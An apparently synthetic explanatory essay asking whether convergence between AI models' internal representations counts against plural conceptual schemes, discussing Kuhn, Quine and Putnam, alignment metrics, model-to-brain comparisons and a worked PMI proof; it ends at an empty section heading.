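# Does Convergence Between AI Models Count Against Plural Machine Conceptual Schemes?

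## What is a conceptual scheme, and how could convergence count against plural ones?

A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that determines which kinds of thing its users recognise, how they sort things into those kinds, and which inferences they draw from one kind to another. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there could be more than one such scheme and, if so, whether one of them would be uniquely correct. Most of the evidence in that dispute concerns humans and comes from the history of science, anthropology and the comparison of languages.

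Artificial neural networks now provide another kind of evidence. Networks that learned from different data, even different kinds of data such as photographs and prose, often arrange the same items in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Even if this is right, it takes several more steps to conclude that there is only one good way to divide up the world, that machines are finding it, and that philosophers who believed in rival schemes were mistaken. To keep these steps separate, it helps to have some idea of what the networks compute and what philosophers have meant by a scheme.

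### How a network turns an input into a vector

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. It receives an image as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and a sentence as numerical codes for words or pieces of words. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to the next layer.

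The weights determine what the network does. They start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them during training. It feeds the network many examples, called the training data, compares each output with a target, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the target is typically the next word of a text. For a vision model, it may be a patch of the picture that the algorithm has hidden. Text, images, audio and video are different modalities, or kinds of data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the standard example of what training can produce. When a network learns to classify images from raw pixels, its early layers may come to respond to edges, and its later layers to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

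When a network processes the word "dog", the activations of all the units in one layer form a list of numbers, or vector. Machine-learning researchers call this vector the network's representation of "dog". In a large model the vector has thousands of entries, so one can think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Huh and colleagues measure how similar two vectors are by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In an invented network with only three units, "dog" might be (2, 1, 0), "cat" (1, 2, 0) and "molasses" (0, 0, 2). The inner product of "dog" and "cat" is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and that of "dog" and "molasses" is 0. The model's kernel is the table of inner products for every pair of items in a test set.

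Training gives one reason to read nearness in this space as similarity. "Dog" and "puppy" turn up in similar surroundings, and a network that gives them similar vectors can use what it has learned about one word when it predicts the text around the other. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), a language model's vector for "dog" lies fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses". The network's later layers give another reason. They work from these vectors, so two inputs with almost the same vector get almost the same treatment from there on. Nearness is therefore some evidence of which inputs the network handles alike, which is why it looks relevant to concepts.

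Vectors from two different models cannot be compared directly, because the seventh unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Researchers instead compare the models' kernels, which record how close together each model places pairs of items. In Huh and colleagues' example, a language model and a vision model agree if the language model places the words "apple" and "orange" about as close together as the vision model places pictures of an apple and an orange. The models' representational alignment is the degree of such agreement over many paired items. Convergence is the further claim that alignment grows as models become larger or more capable.

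Models can also differ in which concepts they place close together. One model might put "dog" closer to "cat", grouping the household pets, while another might put it closer to "wolf", grouping the canines. Both arrangements are sensible, and each would suit a different way of sorting animals.

### Conceptual schemes from Kant to Kuhn

Oprea (2025), in *On the origins of the idea of a conceptual scheme*, traces the idea to Immanuel Kant's distinction between the form of knowledge and its content. Very roughly, the senses deliver the content and the mind supplies the form, for instance by ordering events in space and time and connecting them as causes and effects. Kant thought that all human minds supply the same form. Later relativists agreed that the mind helps shape knowledge but gave up the claim that every mind does so in the same way. On their view, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia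 of Philosophy's *Relativism*, people may construct reality differently because their languages or cultures differ.

W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) describes the conceptual scheme of science as a tool for predicting future experience from past experience. On this view, physical objects are posits that we introduce to make experience manageable. Quine believed in physical objects and not in Homer's gods, but he held that they differ as posits only in degree, because physical objects have proved more useful. He saw our beliefs as a system that meets experience only at its edges. When a prediction fails, we have to change something in the system, but experience leaves us considerable choice about what. Quine's view bears on neural networks because many of them also learn to predict. If many different schemes allow successful prediction, two networks that predict well might end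 up with different ones, whereas they should end up with similar schemes if successful prediction leaves very little room for variation.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that such differences had really occurred. He held that most science proceeds within a paradigm, a body of shared commitments built around exemplary solutions to problems. Occasionally a revolution replaces the paradigm and changes the concepts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* quotes him as saying that scientists had to shift "the whole conceptual web" of space, time, matter and force to get from Newton's physics to Einstein's.

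Astronomy offers the simplest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* notes that in Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory, the term "planet" applied to the Sun but not to the Earth. Copernicus's theory reversed this. The criterion for being a planet also changed. For a Ptolemaic astronomer, a planet is a body that wanders against the background of the fixed stars as seen from the Earth, so the Earth itself can't be one. For a Copernican, a planet is a body that orbits the Sun. This allows new inferences, because if the Earth is a planet, what we learn about it may also apply to Mars. These changes can all occur without any change in the recorded positions of lights in the night sky.

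Kuhn's later work made the idea more precise by treating a scheme as a taxonomy, a division of some subject matter into kinds. He required that any two kinds in a taxonomy either share no members or have one contained in the other. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's concepts of planet would break this rule if they were in the same taxonomy. Both cover Mars and Jupiter, but only Ptolemy's covers the Sun and only Copernicus's covers the Earth. So we cannot add the old kind to the new taxonomy. Kuhn concluded that the terms of the two theories do not translate into each other, but not that the theories cannot be compared. Donald Davidson, by contrast, argued that the idea of alternative conceptual schemes makes no sense.

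### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Philosophers have begun to apply this vocabulary to machines. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues that a language model constructs "a representational world within" and does not refer to the world outside. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies, drawing on Davidson, that the contrast between the model's own world and the world we share may not be coherent. In computer science, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) claims that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently and proposes new words to bridge the gap.

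These disputes mostly set machines against people. Convergence concerns machines and other machines, and here three claims need separating.

- **Actual pluralism**: existing models in fact have different conceptual schemes.
- **Possible pluralism**: equally capable models could have different conceptual schemes, whether or not any now do.
- **Scheme relativism**: what is true, or what there is, depends on a conceptual scheme, and no scheme is uniquely correct.

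Actual pluralism can be false while possible pluralism is true. If every developer used the same textbooks as training data, and every model ended up classing the Earth with the planets, only one scheme would be in use. That would not show that a model trained on different texts, and equally good at predicting eclipses, would have to use the same scheme.

Conversely, two schemes could exist even if possible pluralism is false, at least among highly capable models. Suppose a small, weak model groups whales with fish, a large one groups them with mammals, and the difference affects everything each model does with animals. These models have different schemes. But if every gain in ability pushes models towards the second scheme, no two models of equal and high ability could differ in this way.

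Scheme relativism is a different type of claim because it is about truth, not about who has which concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject points out that diversity alone does not lead to relativism. One can accept both actual and possible pluralism without relativism, for example by holding that Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers had different schemes, that for a while the two predicted the sky about equally well, and that the Copernicans were still right about what orbits what.

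An example of Hilary Putnam's illustrates relativism without pluralism. Three things, A, B and C, lie on a table. By common sense, there are three objects. A mereologist, who holds that any things taken together make up a further object, counts seven: the original three, the pairs A+B, A+C and B+C, and the sum of all three. Putnam held that the situation does not determine how we must use the word "object", so each answer is correct within its own scheme. Now suppose that every model ever built counts three, and even that some fact about learning makes it impossible for a capable model to count otherwise. If Putnam is right, "seven" is still correct relative to the mereologist's scheme, even though no machine uses that scheme.

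### The convergence argument

With these distinctions in place, the tempting line of thought from the beginning comes out as follows.

1. Capable models that differ in their training are increasingly aligned.
2. Alignment of representations is agreement in concepts.
3. The best explanation of the alignment is the structure of the one world behind all the data, and not a shared cause in how people make the models.
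4. So models do not have plural conceptual schemes.
5. So scheme relativism is false.

Huh and colleagues argue for something close to steps 1 and 3. On their account, images and texts are projections of a single underlying reality, and models' vectors become aligned because they all derive from it. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". The remaining steps apply this result to philosophy. Any of the five steps can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test, starting with the measurements.

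Step 1 is an empirical claim, and the result of testing it depends a good deal on which layers, items and measure of similarity researchers choose. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who thinks the hypothesis is wrong, told Quanta Magazine that one central experiment used captioned Wikipedia pictures, whose images and text carry much the same information by design. If better tests showed no growth in alignment, that would mean the models differ, but kernels might still be the right way to compare concepts.

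Step 2 moves from geometry to concepts. It has a respectable precedent in the work of Peter Gärdenfors, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes and which treats concepts as regions in a space organised by similarity. But a region needs a boundary as well as a location, and two people might agree on how similar any two shades are and still disagree about where green stops and blue begins. Step 2 also needs an account of what a vector is about. Philosophers use "representation" for a state that stands for something and can get it wrong, which takes more than a list of numbers. Landau and Keren discuss a case from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in which a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state that dogs do. The problem is to explain why that state is a mistaken representation of a dog and not a correct one of a dog-or-badly-lit-horse. Two models could share the state, and all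 its similarities to other states, and this would still not settle what it represents.

Step 3 concerns the causes of agreement. Two pupils who hand in the same answer may both have worked it out, or both copied it from the same book. Similarly, models trained on the same data may agree only because they learned the same quirks of that data. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of a common world, and agreement between models trained on different modalities is better still, which is why so much of the discussion is about images and text. Even then, the models may have something else in common. Huh and colleagues themselves observe that AI systems are becoming more alike in their architectures, meaning the way their units and layers fit together.

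How much step 4 establishes depends on step 3. If the models agree because people build them alike, we can reject at most actual pluralism, since people could build them differently. Rejecting possible pluralism requires the stronger explanation that the world itself leaves capable learners no alternative. The agreement must also cover enough of what the models represent, because two schemes may agree about apples and oranges but differ about planets.

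Step 5 infers what is true from what models have in common, and Putnam's table shows that this inference needs a further premise. Defenders of the argument can look for one in convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Huh and colleagues compare their own hypothesis to this view. If learners agree, and the best explanation is that they are getting the world right, then the scheme they agree on has a claim to truth that its rivals lack. Kuhn opposed the convergent realist view of progress. He accepted that later science solves more puzzles than earlier science, but denied that this brings it closer to a final true theory. He compared scientific progress to evolution, in which species develop from earlier forms without heading toward an ideal one.

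## What convergence has been found between models?

The convergence argument begins with the empirical claim that capable models are increasingly aligned, even when their training differs. Huh and colleagues gave this claim its present form in a 2024 paper, and other researchers have been testing it since. They hypothesized that networks, even those with different training objectives, are coming to share one statistical model of reality. Such a model captures how probable the events behind our data are and which of them tend to occur together. The hypothesis therefore combines two claims, first that good networks come to represent things alike, and second that what they come to share is a model of the world rather than, say, of the internet. Almost all the measurements concern the first claim.

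That first claim predates the hypothesis. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks with the same architecture on the same images, starting from different random weights. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most closely. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, but the worst-matched reached only about 0.3, so each network had also learned some features of its own. In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak described an "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues accept this scenario and add that the shared representation reflects reality.

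### Scoring the agreement between two models

A network represents an input x as a vector f(x), and its kernel is the inner product K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. An alignment metric m(K₁, K₂) measures how similar two kernels are. Comparing kernels removes some differences between networks that have nothing to do with content. For example, rotating all of a network's vectors together or renumbering its units changes the vectors but not their inner products.

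To compare a model that takes images with one that takes text, researchers need matched pairs, such as photographs x₁, x₂, … and their captions y₁, y₂, …. The vision model's table has ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ in row i and column j, and the language model's table has ⟨g(yᵢ), g(yⱼ)⟩ in the same place. Row i corresponds to the same photograph and caption in both tables, so the tables can be compared even though neither model can process the other's inputs.

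Huh and colleagues mainly rely on the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which uses only a small part of each table. For each item, it counts how many of the k nearest items in one model are also among the k nearest in the other, then divides by k. The score is the average of these fractions. In an invented case with six items and k = 2, the language model puts the household pets together, while the vision model separates furry animals from small, brightly coloured things.

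| Item | Language model's two nearest | Vision model's two nearest | On both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat, goldfish | wolf, cat | cat | 0.5 |
| cat | dog, goldfish | dog, wolf | dog | 0.5 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| goldfish | cat, dog | orange, apple | none | 0 |
| apple | orange, cat | orange, goldfish | orange | 0.5 |
| orange | apple, cat | apple, goldfish | apple | 0.5 |

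The overlaps add up to 3, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.5, which is only slightly better than chance. Each item has n − 1 = 5 possible neighbours. If the vision model's two neighbours were picked at random, each neighbour on the language model's list would have a 2 in 5 chance of being among them, so the expected score would be k/(n − 1) = 0.4. With about a thousand items and k = 10, the expected score from random picks falls to roughly 0.01, and much lower scores become informative.

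The score ignores the order of the neighbours. If the language model's list for "dog" had been cat first and wolf second, it would overlap completely with the vision model's list, which has wolf first and cat second. Yet one model would place the dog closest to another pet and the other would place it closest to another canine, a difference that might separate two ways of sorting animals. The score also ignores everything beyond the k nearest items. Huh and colleagues defend this by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

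They also had a practical reason for their choice. They first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole of both tables, and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. For images and text, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. For vision models alone, most of the metrics they tried gave similar rankings. Across modalities, then, they mainly found that models increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours, which doesn't establish whether the larger arrangement of items is also converging.

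### Vision models compared with one another

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The other 61 were residual networks, an older design. One residual network had random weights, and the other 60 were trained on collections ranging from ordinary photographs to synthetic images.

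Huh and colleagues measured each model's competence on 19 classification tasks from a standard benchmark called VTAB. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then sorted the models into bins by how many tasks they had solved, and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each bin, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset.

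Models that solved more tasks were more aligned with each other, while the weak models varied more. The paper summarizes this as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". But the experiment does not hold training constant. Networks trained only on synthetic images differ from those trained on photographs in their training data as well as their competence. Differences in training data may therefore explain some of the variety among the weak models, and similar photographs may explain some of the likeness among the strong ones.

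Huh and colleagues also draw on experiments that join two networks, a technique called model stitching. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. One network had learned from Places-365 and the other from ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted mostly by object. The hybrid still performed well. Merullo and colleagues later did something similar across modalities, and found that a single linear map from a vision model's vectors into a language model was enough for the combination to describe pictures and answer questions about them.

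Stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed, which a comparison of kernels does not. It is less demanding in another way, because the adapter can stretch some directions of the space and shrink others. Two networks may therefore pass the test and still differ in which items they represent as most alike.

### Language models compared with vision models

In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, with vision transformers of several sizes. Some of the vision models had been trained to classify labelled images and others to reconstruct hidden patches, while the DINOv2 models had been trained on images without any labels. The experiment also included CLIP models, which are a less independent test because they were trained on language too, by matching images with captions.

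The test items were 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The researchers gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model, so they compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Within each layer of a language model, they averaged the vectors for all the pieces of the caption. The vector for the last piece alone had shown no strong alignment.

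Huh and colleagues measured the quality of each language model by how well it predicted a large sample of web text. Models that predicted the text better tended to align more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP models scored higher than the others, as one would expect, but their alignment fell after further training on image classification alone.

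The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the chance level for this test is about 0.0098, or a tenth of a neighbour. The models therefore agreed about sixteen times as often as unrelated lists would, but still disagreed on more than eight neighbours in ten. Keeping only the best combination of layers also raises the score somewhat, whether or not two models have anything in common. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with "major differences left to explain".

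A rising score means that the models have more in common than before, but the score alone is not enough to determine why they still differ. If most of the remaining gap reflects stable differences in how the models arrange things, there is still plenty of room for different schemes. There is less room if the gap is mostly noise or comes from captions that leave out much of what a picture shows.

Huh and colleagues next asked whether more aligned models are also better at other tasks. They expected this if models are approaching an accurate picture of reality. They compared each language model's alignment with DINOv2 to its results on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. More aligned models did better on both. The relationship was roughly linear on HellaSwag, while performance on GSM8K rose more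 abruptly among the better-aligned models.

This fits the hypothesis but is not strong evidence for it. Larger models with more training tend to be better at most things, so alignment and test results could rise together without either explaining the other. The link also appears weaker among newer models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original set-up with 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models partly continued the old trend when ability was measured with HellaSwag. On GSM8K and three other tests of reasoning and knowledge, however, they kept improving while their alignment with DINOv2 levelled off. If that result holds up, a language model can become considerably more capable without becoming any more like a vision model.

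### Comparisons with the brain

Huh and colleagues mention more briefly that networks also resemble brains. This evidence bears on the causes of agreement. Two vision models may be alike because engineers borrow each other's designs, but borrowing is a weaker explanation for a resemblance between a transformer and a monkey's visual cortex.

Researchers usually compare networks with brains by linear prediction rather than by comparing kernels. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person or an animal, fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded brain activity from the network's vectors, and test the formula on pictures they had held back. If the formula predicts well, the network's vectors contain the information needed to predict the brain's response. The network and the brain may still differ in which pictures they represent as similar, because the formula can give great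 weight to some directions in the network's space and ignore the rest.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, applied this test to more than 600 vision models. They used eight sets of recordings, taken from electrodes in macaques and from brain scans or scalp sensors in humans. Predictions improved with more training data and computing power, then levelled off on all eight sets. Architecture made a large difference when models had little training. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system, did well almost at once, while vision transformers lagged behind. The gaps narrowed with more training, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Gokce and colleagues suggest that training on natural images at large scale pushes different architectures towards a common way of representing them.

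That may be right, but similar scores are weaker evidence for it than similar kernels would be, because two networks could predict a brain equally well while capturing different parts of its response. The plateau also does not seem to be a fixed limit. When Gokce and colleagues trained some networks further on brain recordings, the average score of a small transformer rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying images fell from 0.783 to 0.769. The most brain-like version of the network was therefore not the best classifier, though the differences are small.

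A network's training images also affect how well it matches the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained the same architecture from scratch on ten million images of one of three types: ordinary photographs of human surroundings, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. Training improved the prediction of brain activity in all three cases, but ordinary photographs improved it most. Evidently, a network can learn part of what it shares with the human visual system from scenes that people rarely see. That part is good evidence for structure common to many kinds of image. The advantage of the photographs suggests that the rest depends on training with images of the sort of things humans see.

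For language, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. They concluded that larger and better models generally align more closely with the brain. However, one of these studies, by Lin and colleagues, found a possible artefact. Larger models usually have longer vectors, which give the linear formula more numbers to work with. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed.

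Researchers can also treat brain recordings as a modality, alongside images and text. Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, compared 14 networks that process EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, using recordings of six people watching the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Within each family of networks, those that were better at recovering general features of the signal were also more aligned with networks from other families, both in their nearest neighbours and in CKA. Across modalities, the better EEG networks were closer to language models in CKA, but not consistently in their nearest neighbours, and the results for vision models were mixed. With so few networks and participants, these results are preliminary, but they make it harder to assume that convergence within a modality will carry over to others.

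### How researchers have received the hypothesis

In January 2026 Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community thinks the hypothesis is obvious and the other half thinks it is "obviously wrong". Recent papers are similarly divided. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across modalities and architectures "already overwhelming". Koepke and colleagues, including Efros, judge the evidence much weaker than later citations of the original paper suggest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, after a statistical correction, models still come to share local neighbourhoods, but most of the trend towards a shared overall arrangement disappears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the overall trend can survive the correction, and treats global convergence as an open question.

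Researchers disagree partly about how far the findings generalise. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset may not carry over to a "weirder" one. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubts that any simple explanation will fit systems with a trillion parameters.

Isola and Efros also disagree about what to look for. Isola finds the cases where models converge more compelling than those where they may not, because science aims to "find the universals". Efros thinks researchers learn more from the differences, and notes that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Isola's preference suits a search for what models have in common, but it is less suited to deciding whether they have different conceptual schemes, because a pluralist can accept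 that two schemes overlap, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's did.

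## Why would different models converge?

Agreement between models counts against possible pluralism only if capable learners could hardly avoid agreeing. Huh and colleagues give two reasons to think so. They describe three pressures that narrow the range of representations a network can end up with, and they prove that in a simplified world, learners working from different modalities arrive at the same kernel.

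### Three pressures towards one representation

A network that only has to tell pictures of dogs from pictures of goldfish can use almost any representation, even one that records just how orange the picture is. That representation is no longer good enough if the network must also tell dogs from wolves and count the animals. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can solve all of them. Each training example also adds a constraint, and predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to many tasks at once.

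A representation that solves ten tasks also solves any five of them, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of solutions. But the remaining solutions may still be very different, and two models are under the same pressure to converge only if their tasks overlap. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common.

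According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to converge because they can compute more functions. If one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it, while smaller networks may each miss it in different ways. The argument depends on its opening assumption, "Suppose there is a globally optimal representation". For models with different training objectives to converge, those objectives must also have similar optima.

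The optimum may not be unique, because training usually scores a network's outputs and leaves its inner layers free to vary. For example, a layer might have two units, one active for tame animals and one for canines, so that "dog" is (1, 1), "cat" is (1, 0) and "wolf" is (0, 1). If we double the first number in every vector and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, the outputs stay the same, but the inner product of "dog" and "cat" becomes 4, while that of "dog" and "wolf" stays at 1. If we instead do this to the second number, the two inner products swap. By this measure, "dog" is closer to "cat" in the first network and closer to "wolf" in the second, but no amount of data can distinguish the networks, because they give the same output for every input.

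So something else must determine which of several equally good solutions a network reaches. Huh and colleagues' third pressure, the simplicity bias hypothesis, is meant to fill this gap. It holds that networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Developers sometimes encourage this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour simple solutions even without it. For the bias to produce convergence, there must be one simplest solution, or a group of very similar ones, and the same solutions must be simple for different networks. What is simple for a network depends partly on its architecture, so shared design may again help explain convergence.

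### How training chooses among equally good solutions

Two recent results show how such a choice can work in networks simple enough for exact proofs. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study deep linear networks, which have no non-linear step between layers. They train two of these networks on the same underlying data, but first scramble each network's inputs with a different invertible matrix to represent different modalities. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They show that almost all of the best solutions are unaligned, for the same reason as in the dog and wolf example, but that this method finds the aligned ones. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale.

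Ziyin and Chuang argue that none of the three pressures causes the convergence. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so they are equally simple in that sense and equally good at every task. But the randomness and finite steps of training act like a small extra penalty, and the solutions that minimise this penalty are all aligned. The models therefore converge, but not because the aligned solutions give a better picture of the world than the others. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six things that break this convergence, including weight decay and features that only one of the two networks can see. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* adds that their model may be too simple to explain practical networks, since it makes all the layers of a network equivalent to a single one.

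*From Plato to Aristotle* has a theorem about linear autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. In an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the starting weights permanently affect how far the network stretches each direction. Two runs with different starting weights therefore differ in how similar their representations of any two inputs are. Weight decay removes this difference, but more data does not.

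The theorem is consistent with Ziyin and Chuang's claim that weight decay is a cause of disagreement, because it concerns reruns on the same kind of input, while they compare networks whose inputs have been transformed differently. In these simple networks, weight decay can make reruns agree and also prevent agreement between models of different modalities. Agreement between two runs of one model is therefore poor evidence that a model of another modality would agree too.

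### The proof that every modality yields the same kernel

In their mathematical argument, Huh and colleagues avoid the problem of stretched directions by choosing a learner whose score is an inner product. Stretching a direction would change the score, so training fixes the kernel directly.

Huh and colleagues begin with a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events, Z = (z₁, …, z_T), with an unknown probability distribution. Nobody has direct access to the events, but each modality has an observation function that turns an event into an observation, such as an image x or a piece of text y. Huh and colleagues assume that these functions are deterministic and one-to-one, so each function always turns the same event into the same observation and different events into different observations.

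The learner has to learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. The co-occurrence probability P(x_a, x_b) is the chance that two observations drawn from within a fixed time window are x_a and x_b. P(x_a) is the chance of observing x_a, whatever occurs near it.

The learner is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling two types of pair apart. Positive pairs come from within the window, and negative pairs consist of two observations drawn independently. If half the pairs are positive, the odds that a given pair is positive are P(x_a, x_b) to P(x_a)P(x_b). The best score the learner can give the pair is the logarithm of these odds, known as the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

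PMI(x_a, x_b) = log [ P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a) P(x_b)) ]

PMI is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would lead us to expect, zero for independent things, and negative for things that tend to occur apart. Since the learner's score is an inner product, the best learner satisfies

⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ = PMI(x_a, x_b) + c_X

where c_X is the same for every pair. Some such constant is usually necessary, because not every table of numbers is a possible table of inner products. For example, no vector has a negative inner product with itself. Huh and colleagues show that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, which roughly requires each event to be much more likely than usual close to another occurrence of itself.

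Finally, the one-to-one assumption connects the modalities. If x_a appears exactly when z_a happens, the two have the same probabilities, and so does the matching text y_a. It follows that

⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

Apart from the constants, the image model and the text model have the same kernel, although neither has seen the other's data.

### A worked example, and a caption that merges two events

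Suppose there are only three events. A dog is in view in event a, a wolf in b, and a goldfish in c. The table gives the probability of each pair of events within the window.

| | a (dog) | b (wolf) | c (goldfish) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (dog) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| b (wolf) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| c (goldfish) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With natural logarithms, PMI(a, a) = ln(0.20 / (0.35 × 0.35)) = 0.49. For the dog and the wolf, PMI(a, b) = ln(0.10 / (0.35 × 0.35)) = −0.20, and for the dog and the goldfish, PMI(a, c) = ln(0.05 / (0.35 × 0.30)) = −0.74. If we add 0.2 to every entry, the PMI matrix becomes a possible kernel, so its entries can be inner products of vectors. To two decimal places, these vectors can be (0.83, 0, 0) for the dog, (0, 0.83, 0) for the wolf and (−0.65, −0.65, 0.39) for the goldfish. An image model could learn them from pictures,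 and a text model could learn a rotated version from the words "dog", "wolf" and "goldfish".

Suppose the captions use the word "canine" for both dogs and wolves. For the text model, a pair of canines then has probability 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60, and a single canine has probability 0.70. The PMI of "canine" with itself is therefore ln(0.60 / 0.49) = 0.20. The image model has a PMI of 0.49 for two dogs and −0.20 for a dog and a wolf. The text model has 0.20 for both, so it cannot recover the distinction, and more captions of this kind would not help. The two models still agree about goldfish, because the PMI of "canine" and "goldfish" is also −0.74.

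The text model has learned the exact statistics of a world divided into canines and goldfish, just as the image model has learned those of a world divided more finely. The proof doesn't establish which division to use, because it starts from a given list of events. Huh and colleagues even allow that an event may be only a label for matching up observations, with no further physical meaning. Their assumption that observations are one-to-one guarantees that all modalities divide the world into the same items. Much of what pluralists dispute is whether different learners must divide it the same way.

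PMI also leaves out much about the items. It is symmetric, so it does not record which of two events came first or which caused the other, and it covers only pairs. Two astronomers with the same records of lights in the sky could calculate the same PMI for every pair of observations, even if only one of them counted the Earth as a planet.

### Colours and captions

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They took 300,000 random pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the pixels in each pair at most four pixels apart, and calculated the PMI of their colours. They turned high PMI into short distances and found the three-dimensional arrangement that best fitted those distances. For text, they gave two language models short sentences containing 20 colour words, such as "This color is" followed by the word, and arranged the resulting vectors in the same way.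 One model had learned contrastively and the other by predicting missing words. After rotation and scaling, the arrangements looked roughly alike. They also resembled CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences.

This is good evidence that pictures and text can have the same statistical structure. It is weaker evidence about vision models, because Huh and colleagues calculated PMI directly from the pixels, without training a network on them. Colour is also a favourable case, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface, so colours that occur together tend to be similar. Animals or tools that occur together need not be. The test also covers only the arrangement of 20 colours, not the boundaries between them.

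The one-to-one assumption clearly fails for most pictures and captions. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put in a picture. They suggest that when two modalities carry different information, the information they share limits how far alignment can rise.

To test this, they had a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, summarise detailed image descriptions at various lengths. Average alignment between vision and language models increased with caption length. Their theory predicts this, since a longer caption can keep "wolf" where a shorter one has only "canine". But a longer caption also gives the language model more words to average over, which might make its vectors less noisy whatever the words describe. Adding irrelevant text to the short captions would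 help separate the two explanations. Tests with many captions per image pose a stronger challenge to the same idea.

### Shared attributes as an alternative to PMI

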